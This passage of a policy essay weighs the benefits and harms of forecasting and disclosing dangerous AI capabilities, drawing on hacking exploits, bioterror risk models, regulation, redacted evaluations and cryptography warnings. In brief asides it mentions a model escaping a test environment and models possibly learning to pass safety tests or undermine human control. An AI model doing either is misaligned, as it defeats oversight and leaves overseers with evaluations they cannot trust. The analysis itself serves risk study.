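An experiment by Epoch AI shows why that last stage matters. Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before they send the update to users, leaving an interval called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser in an isolated environment. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information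 that was public when each version came out. A user could have had files stolen just by visiting a hostile web page.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. A newcomer would pay more, because Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building the environment and running preliminary tests. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success, but they do not regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models. They reported an unpublished flaw that the most recent attacks used, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October.

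A simple calculation shows how much faster updates could help. Suppose that a company sends updates every T days, that each fix becomes public at a random point in the cycle and that attackers need a days to build an attack. If T is larger than a, users are exposed for an average of

(T − a)² / (2T)

days per fix, assuming that they install updates at once. With attackers who need two days, a four-week cycle leaves about 12 days of exposure and a weekly cycle about 1.8. If attackers need only half a day, the weekly figure rises to about 3. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates weekly, and Ament and colleagues warn that this may not be fast enough. They also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

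Browsers are a favourable case because they have large security teams and can update themselves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that patch gaps also exist in phone operating systems and router software. For systems that update more slowly, a programme that finds thousands of flaws could help attackers for a time, because every published fix reveals where the flaw was.

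Defenders also need access to capable models, and government restrictions can cut it off. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce tried to keep a dangerous capability from attackers by ordering Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, including defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning.

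Open-weight models can partly fill such a gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The spread of these models therefore helps defenders too, and a forecast that includes only new attackers will overstate the harm.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

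A health ministry that hears that a model has passed a virology test still doesn't know how many lives are at risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, tries to bridge this gap for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Expected deaths per year are

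Σ (A × L × O × R) × E × D

The sum covers three groups of people: biologists with laboratory doctorates, graduates in science and technology, and everyone else. For each group, A is the number of people, L is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, O is the share of those who would get past the police and other obstacles, and R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

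AI has its effect mainly through L. In Righetti's scenario, a model enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, as measured in a controlled trial, and helps to produce attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. Without new protections, the estimated chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the report gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths with AI.

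Righetti's estimates of the annual chance of an epidemic are very uncertain. The 90 per cent range is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent with it, so the ranges overlap. The estimates depend heavily on how many people would try to cause one, for which there is little evidence because such attacks have been very rare.

The model may be more useful for comparing protections than for predicting deaths. Because it multiplies its factors, halving the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic halves expected deaths, whatever the other values are. In Righetti's central estimate, that would save 7,000 lives a year. Officials could compare several measures this way even if they do not trust the total. A similar model for hacking would need different factors, such as the number of vulnerable organisations and how quickly they recover.

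Righetti's calculation starts from the result of a human trial, and trials take months to plan and run. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to forecast such results for new models. They define uplift as

U = HAI / H

where HAI is people's performance at a harmful task with the model's help and H is their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. Researchers would measure U for several older models in human trials, then fit a regression on the models' benchmark scores:

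U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is a constant measuring how much uplift changes with that score. Forecasters would enter a new model's benchmark scores to calculate its expected uplift. They would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a preset level.

The formula would save time, but so far it is only a proposal, and few trials exist to fit it to. With five trials and five benchmarks, it could fit almost any results perfectly without being able to predict new ones. A weighted sum also rises by the same amount for every extra point on a benchmark, so it would miss a sudden uplift. If people cannot do the task at all without help, H is zero and U is infinite. A regression cannot use an infinite value, yet Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a sign of a new danger that deserves the closest scrutiny.

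Uplift is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how many more people can do the task. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent has an uplift of 5, while one that raises it from 20 to 40 per cent has an uplift of 2. Among a million people, the first adds 4,000 who can do the task and the second adds 200,000. Righetti's formula uses the change in the share of people who can do the task, which can't be calculated from a forecast of U alone.

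For ethical reasons, the trials have to use safe substitutes for harmful tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, so nearly three quarters could still be unexplained. The link between benchmarks and real ability may also change when developers train for particular skills. For example, a regression that relied heavily on CyberGym would have ranked GLM-5.3 above models that outperform it on longer attacks.

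### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must define levels for each risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

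This is a duty to forecast, but a limited one. Each company has to estimate when its own models will reach a capability, but not when the capability will spread to other developers. A company that has already reached its top level for hacking has no further level to forecast. Companies send their estimates to the European Commission. The code requires them to publish only a summary of their safety framework, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks, so a hospital may never see a forecast that would have helped it prepare.

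American state laws concentrate on present risks and past incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A developer could meet all these requirements without estimating when its models will cross the next threshold. However, if a developer includes forecasting in its published framework, California's law requires it to follow that commitment.

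Frameworks and incident reports can still improve forecasts made by others. Officials who read that a model has escaped from a test environment, for example, learn something about what other developers' models may soon do. But because an incident report comes after the event, it can help them prepare for a capability to spread to other models, not for its first appearance.

### Telling defenders what a model can do

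Someone also has to pass the information to people who can use it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a clearinghouse within the US government. Developers and independent researchers would send it evidence that a model has a capability with both protective and harmful uses. The clearinghouse would pass the important reports to groups of agencies responsible for defence in each field, which would analyse them and respond. The paper recommends that Congress create the clearinghouse and strengthen reporting requirements, and that developers prepare response plans and help identify capabilities useful to defenders.

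The proposal borrows from the way researchers report software flaws, but a flaw usually has one owner who can fix it, while a model's new hacking ability affects thousands of organisations that cannot remove it. Rapid disclosure therefore helps only if the agencies can use a report to give those organisations advice or money. The proposal also covers only American companies and agencies, although the models that spread hacking ability in 2026 were mostly Chinese.

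IAPS's system would report existing capabilities rather than forecast new ones. It could still let governments and defenders start preparing for a capability to spread on the day a developer finds it, instead of the day the developer announces it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, so an early report might have added several weeks to a buffer of four or five months.

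### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

Governments have also issued warnings without such a system. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to act. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports the alliance's view that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away and that whole organisations and the whole of society would have to respond.

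The warning was a good forecast of spread. Within about a month Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack, and in August Z.ai released a model it had trained on hacking tasks. But the warning would have been hard to prove wrong, because "only months away" has no probability or exact date, and leading closed models could already carry out such attacks in tests.

In October, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that the month became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes emergency security teams as strained, reads the strain as a sign that the system is working, and expects the number of discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because it includes flaws that defenders found before attackers did. It also does not show whether the June warning led anyone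 to prepare, since nobody knows how many organisations would have acted without it.

### Objections to relying on public warnings

Regulators depend on companies for much of their evidence. This is a serious problem for forecasts of when a capability will arrive, because only the developer can see its unfinished models and plans. It matters less for forecasts of how the capability will spread, because AISI and CAISI can compare open-weight models with closed ones themselves, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on the open-weight models.

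Official knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 30 March 2026 that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company. Eight days later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Legislation is even slower to adapt. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, about 17 months before it first applies. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons for hacking would grow roughly twelvefold in that period. A law that names a specific test or score could be obsolete before it takes effect, so a duty to keep forecasts up to date may stay useful longer than a fixed threshold.

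Repeated false alarms could do lasting damage. If each one led a fifth of the organisations that still respond to warnings to stop doing so, only about half would respond after three false alarms. The problem is worse for rare disasters, because even an accurate warning can look like a false alarm. If the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic were 1 per cent a year, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of ten years passing without one.

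Defenders can argue that many precautions are worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Fixing these would also stop ordinary criminals. If a warning recommends such measures and turns out to be false, little is wasted, so the people who issued it should lose less credibility.

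The case for precautions such as patching is stronger than the case for forecasts meant to prompt them. Many organisations have had good reasons to patch their systems for years and have not done so, which suggests that lack of notice was not the main obstacle. Old equipment and shortages of money and staff may matter more, and a forecast helps with those only if it leads to more funding.

Forecasts matter most for measures that are too expensive to justify by ordinary threats alone. Let c be the cost of a measure, b the ordinary harm it prevents, d the further harm it prevents if attackers gain the new capability, and p the probability that they do. The measure is worth taking if

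b + p × d > c

Suppose that patching costs a hospital 1 unit and prevents 1.5 units of ordinary harm. The hospital should patch whatever the forecast. Replacing old equipment costs 10 units, prevents 6 units of ordinary harm and would prevent another 20 if the capability spreads, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of spread is above 20 per cent. A credible forecast that raises this probability from 10 to 40 per cent would change the hospital's decision if it arrives early enough to buy and install the equipment.

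## How a forecast can help rival developers and attackers

A forecast that leads a hospital to replace old equipment can also lead an investor to fund a rival model, or an intelligence agency to plan a theft. Forecasts of dangerous abilities are therefore dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. The fifth premise holds only if the protective uses outweigh the harmful ones.

How much a forecast helps rivals and attackers depends on what the forecaster releases. The forecast itself may be one sentence, for example that there is a 60 per cent chance that a model will be able to break into well-defended networks by next summer. Defenders, attackers and investors can all use it. The method behind it, such as a formula or a way of testing small models, is mainly useful to people who train models. The data may include the scores of a company's unreleased models and details of how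 it trains them. Competitors would gain most from such data, but outside evaluators also need it to check the forecast.

### Methods that also guide training

A method that predicts an ability from small, cheap models also lets a developer look for cheaper ways to produce it. Patel and colleagues, for example, used very small models to compare 25 collections of training text at very little cost. Training a larger model only on the collection predicted to be best, instead of training one on each of the 25, would cut the cost by about 96 per cent, though the prediction might be wrong. Someone who wanted a model for hacking could compare collections of hacking material in the same way.

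Other forecasting methods can also help developers improve their models. If researchers found an internal mechanism that forms before hacking ability, a developer could try to make that mechanism form sooner. Partial solutions, which forecasters use as hints, can help developers train models on hard problems.

The main counterargument is that leading developers have commercial reasons to invent forecasting methods anyway. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores before academics had published most of the methods for doing so. Publication probably helps smaller developers more than the leaders, but this is only partly reassuring because several of the developers catching up publish their models' weights. There is no public case of a forecasting method leading to a dangerous model that would not otherwise have existed.

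### Investment and racing

Forecasts can also attract investment. Ganguli and colleagues believed that predictable returns already encourage companies to build larger models. If so, a forecast of a specific valuable ability would remove some of investors' remaining uncertainty. For example, a forecast that models will soon find software flaws better than any human expert would give investors a new reason to fund such a model.

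This is a judgement about motives, and Ganguli and colleagues did not measure how much a forecast changes spending. There is some evidence that investors move money quickly in response to news of AI abilities. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared after warnings about AI and encryption in early December 2026. But cybersecurity companies sell protection, so the rise in their shares does not show that warnings increase funding for more dangerous models.

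Developers may also have little need for forecasts to raise money. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A company growing that fast has more money for compute and will probably train its next model whatever anyone predicts about hacking. A forecast could still influence what the company trains the model to do, or lead a government that had stayed out of the race to join it.

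In the usual game-theory models of a race, developers can give up some safety to move faster, and whether knowing a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous depends on how much extra effort affects who wins. If it has little effect, developers gain little by cutting corners, whatever they know about each other. When it matters more, secrecy is the greater danger, perhaps because developers who cannot see their rivals' progress fear the worst. Openness becomes the greater danger only when extra effort nearly decides the winner. Companies that expect the first developer of self-improving AI to stay ahead permanently may think they are in that last situation.

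### What attackers and military planners learn

A public warning, such as the one the Five Eyes issued in June 2026, reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. Two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a similar warning in an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies thought organisations had only months to prepare, and expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets.

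A criminal group that would need a year to write its own hacking tools might save its money and wait if it learns from a forecast that a model will soon make them cheap. Thieves can use a forecast that one developer will reach a capability first to decide whose model weights to steal. A forecast could also bring some attacks forward, because someone who knows of a secret software flaw has a reason to exploit it before better models help the owner find and fix it. And an intelligence agency that expects to break a form of encryption in a few years can start recording encrypted messages now.

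This argument is inferred from incentives, since attackers rarely explain their planning. However, a general warning probably tells professional attackers little, because they follow the technology closely and can try the available models themselves. Hospital managers have other work to do and may learn a great deal from it. Defenders also need a shared signal more than attackers do, because thousands of organisations have to act, while a single attacker does not have to coordinate with anyone. A broad forecast therefore probably favours defence. A detailed forecast that identifies the developer, the month and the kind of system at risk is less favourable to defenders.

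### Warnings as publicity

AI companies can also benefit from alarming forecasts about their own products. A warning that the next model will be dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is, and it may support regulation that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies, which were preparing to go public, as trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that it would release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities.

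The timing suggests OpenAI may have had a motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't mean it did. Astra later broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, so the warning had a factual basis.

A company can also have reasons to understate a danger, such as when a higher estimate would trigger expensive precautions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its policy requires more precautions. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been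 more informative. Because companies may overstate or understate danger, readers cannot correct for bias just by discounting every warning.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to publish a conclusion together with its evidence. METR estimated that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

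METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A competitor could use data on which uses of AI speed up research the most to decide where to put its effort. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful facts for METR was when most employees got access to each model, including models that Anthropic never released. A rival with those dates could work out how far behind it was. But the information is also commercially valuable, so a company would want to hide it even if it had no concern about safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly gave both reasons and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's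 work harder to check.

METR did not endorse the reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff did not all agree. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of either 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Other experts might have narrowed that range if they had seen the evidence.

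### The cryptography statement

A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects data on the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

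The companies urged everyone to move sooner to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, because the US standards for it do not share the weaknesses. They also brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Organisations can follow this advice without knowing what the weaknesses are, so the companies could keep them secret.

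Attackers now also know that the weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them and that the newer standards are the wrong place to look. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, a third developer with similar models could probably do the same. Other people can treat the announcement as a forecast of what the next group of models will be able to do, although it was not one. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

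Secrecy also made the warning harder to understand. Caputo and colleagues describe a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. On Monday, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The joint statement followed on Saturday, partly to calm people. Without technical details, the public could not easily tell that Monday's attack and Saturday's weaknesses were unrelated.

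Anthropic had been far more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so attackers had nothing to gain from the details at that point.

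Openness had a clear benefit in that case. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new standards. Public attacks can eliminate weak candidates before anyone depends on them and give people more confidence in those that survive. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the mathematical problems behind such methods. Together, the two announcements suggest a reasonable rule of publishing a finding's details while nobody depends on the weak system and withholding them once many people do. The rule is harder to apply to forecasts of hacking ability, because the vulnerable systems are nearly always in use already.

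### The case for openness

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the project that became METR, made an influential argument that sharing information about what existing models can and cannot do reduces risk substantially, even if it also attracts investment. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security, and that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He also argued that people who build models already have a good sense of those abilities, so published results mostly inform everyone else. In his view, the most enthusiastic builders are pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little speed. His rough guess was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

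Some of the lost time may also be regained later. If investors pay for the easy improvements now, later investors will find fewer of them. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he thought any figure from zero to 0.9 days was reasonable. An extra day may be worth more once models are powerful, because researchers can then study the real dangers. If it is worth twice as much as a day now, regaining half a day cancels the loss, while regaining a quarter of a day leaves a net loss equivalent to half a day now.

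This argument applies only partly to forecasts of hacking ability. Christiano was mainly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, and less with people using them for attacks. He was also discussing information about existing models, which attackers can often test for themselves. In 2023, he expected most of the acceleration to come from extra investment and little from rivals learning to do better research. That is less certain now that AI does a large share of the research, because knowing how a competitor uses it could be a significant advantage.

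Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more recent case for transparency, also about loss of control. Cotra thinks that experts have to develop standards before independent auditors can verify that AI companies are safe, as many people want them to. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on existing tests may only mean that the model learned to pass them. Experts cannot develop the missing standards from judgements whose basis is secret.

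The same is true of forecasting, which is at least as immature. Lourie and colleagues could show how often scaling trends fail only because other researchers had published their results. If developers keep their best forecasts and data private, outsiders will not find similar errors in them.

### The case for restraint

Supporters of restraint can accept much of this and still object to publishing everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding some safety information: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, as details of compute and training are. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees' and let them publish their conclusions, with whatever evidence they can share. This protects the data, but the public then has to trust the evaluator, as the METR case shows.

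Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds a forecast can still publish it later. This is a reason to wait when the effects are uncertain. But delay does more harm to a forecast than to most publications, because a forecast is meant to give people time to prepare.

A harmful method is also more likely to be published when several groups know about it. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the method is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 65 per cent. Because the most optimistic group decides for everyone, developers have reason to consult others before publishing a method, even when they are confident that it is safe.

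Some critics of openness also doubt that people would use the information well. If governments and companies have no workable plan for responding to dangerous abilities, learning about them sooner achieves little, while rivals still benefit from the published information. Internal measurements are especially useful to rivals because they show which lines of research succeed. A law requiring all leading developers to publish the same data would remove the disadvantage of being the only company to do so, but weaker developers could still learn from all of them.

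### How much acceleration would cancel the benefit

The decision example from the discussion of developers shows roughly how much harm publishing a forecast could do before it outweighed the benefit. It assumes that the next model has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous jump that would cause 20 units of harm. Preparing does the equivalent of 1 unit of harm and averts 40 per cent of the harm from a jump. The forecast correctly predicts 80 per cent of jumps and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

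With the forecast, a jump costs 13 units if there was an alarm and 20 if there was not, or 14.4 on average. A model that does not jump costs 0.05 on average because of false alarms. If q is the chance of a jump, the expected cost is

14.4q + 0.05(1 − q)

At 10 per cent this gives the earlier figure of about 1.49, compared with 2.0 without a forecast. If publishing the forecast also makes the jump more likely, by attracting money or helping rivals, the expected cost rises. It reaches 2.0 when q is about 13.6 per cent, and above that everyone would have been better off without the forecast.

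A small effect on rival developers would be enough to reach that point. If publication led one more developer to attempt a similar model, with an independent 4 per cent chance of producing the jump, the chance that at least one developer would produce it would rise from 10 to 13.6 per cent. Greater accuracy would help only a little, since even a perfect forecast would no longer bring a net benefit once the combined chance reached about 15.4 per cent.

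However, a developer can also use a forecast without publishing it, and then the loss is 1.49 with no added risk. Publishing is better only if it brings a further benefit, such as letting hospitals and software companies prepare too. The next table shows the highest chance of a jump at which publishing is still worthwhile, for different shares of the harm that everyone's preparation averts after an alarm.

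| Harm averted after a public alarm | Limit compared with no forecast | Limit compared with private use |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| 60% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| 80% | 24.5% | 18.1% |

In the first row, publication adds nothing to what the developer achieves alone, so any increase in the danger makes publication worse than private use. In the last row, the danger could rise by 80% before private use became the better choice. The table somewhat overstates the case for publication, because it keeps the cost of preparing at 1 unit even when many more organisations prepare.

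Nobody has measured how much publishing a forecast changes the chance of a dangerous jump. It could raise the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, in which case even a small benefit to defenders would justify publication, or by several points. The effect probably depends on what the forecaster publishes. A date range for a capability that every developer is already pursuing should raise the chance very little, while a tested method for predicting which training data makes models good at hacking could raise it much more.

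### Between secrecy and publication

One compromise is to tell governments privately. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with the cryptographic weaknesses, and the coordinated-disclosure system that IAPS proposes would make it routine. Private notice gives officials time to prepare a public warning while revealing little to rivals. But a government could also be an attacker. The NSA, for instance, protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it could use early notice to exploit a weakness as well as repair it. Nothing in the public record indicates that the NSA exploited the cryptographic weaknesses.

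Companies also decide which public bodies to tell. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". In a reply with the same title and date, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also saw the refusal as a sign that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

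Anthropic's concern about helping rivals justifies keeping the evidence from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse legislators who request the evidence and agree to keep it confidential. The remaining risk is that someone on the committee leaks it.

Another option is to publish later, which suits data and methods better than forecasts. In the earlier example, a government had ten months' notice and needed four to decide and find money. Holding the forecast back for three months would leave it three months, rather than six, to do the work before the capability arrived. Data about past research becomes less useful to rivals with time. If competitors are only about four months behind, year-old details of a company's training should teach them little, but outside researchers could still use them to check old forecasts. Anthropic could release METR's redacted evidence on such a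 schedule, but White's letter gave no release date.

The third course is to publish conclusions without the methods. Outsiders could not examine the reasoning, but they could eventually check the forecasts against events, which is an advantage over other secret assessments. If a developer published dated forecasts with probabilities, anyone could later count how many of the events it rated at 80 per cent had happened. Ten or twenty such forecasts would give some evidence of the developer's reliability without revealing how it made them. Dangerous jumps are too rare to supply that many results quickly, so the developer would also need to forecast more ordinary things, such as its next model's score on a public hacking test. A good record on those would give the public only indirect evidence about the rare cases, though more than it has now.
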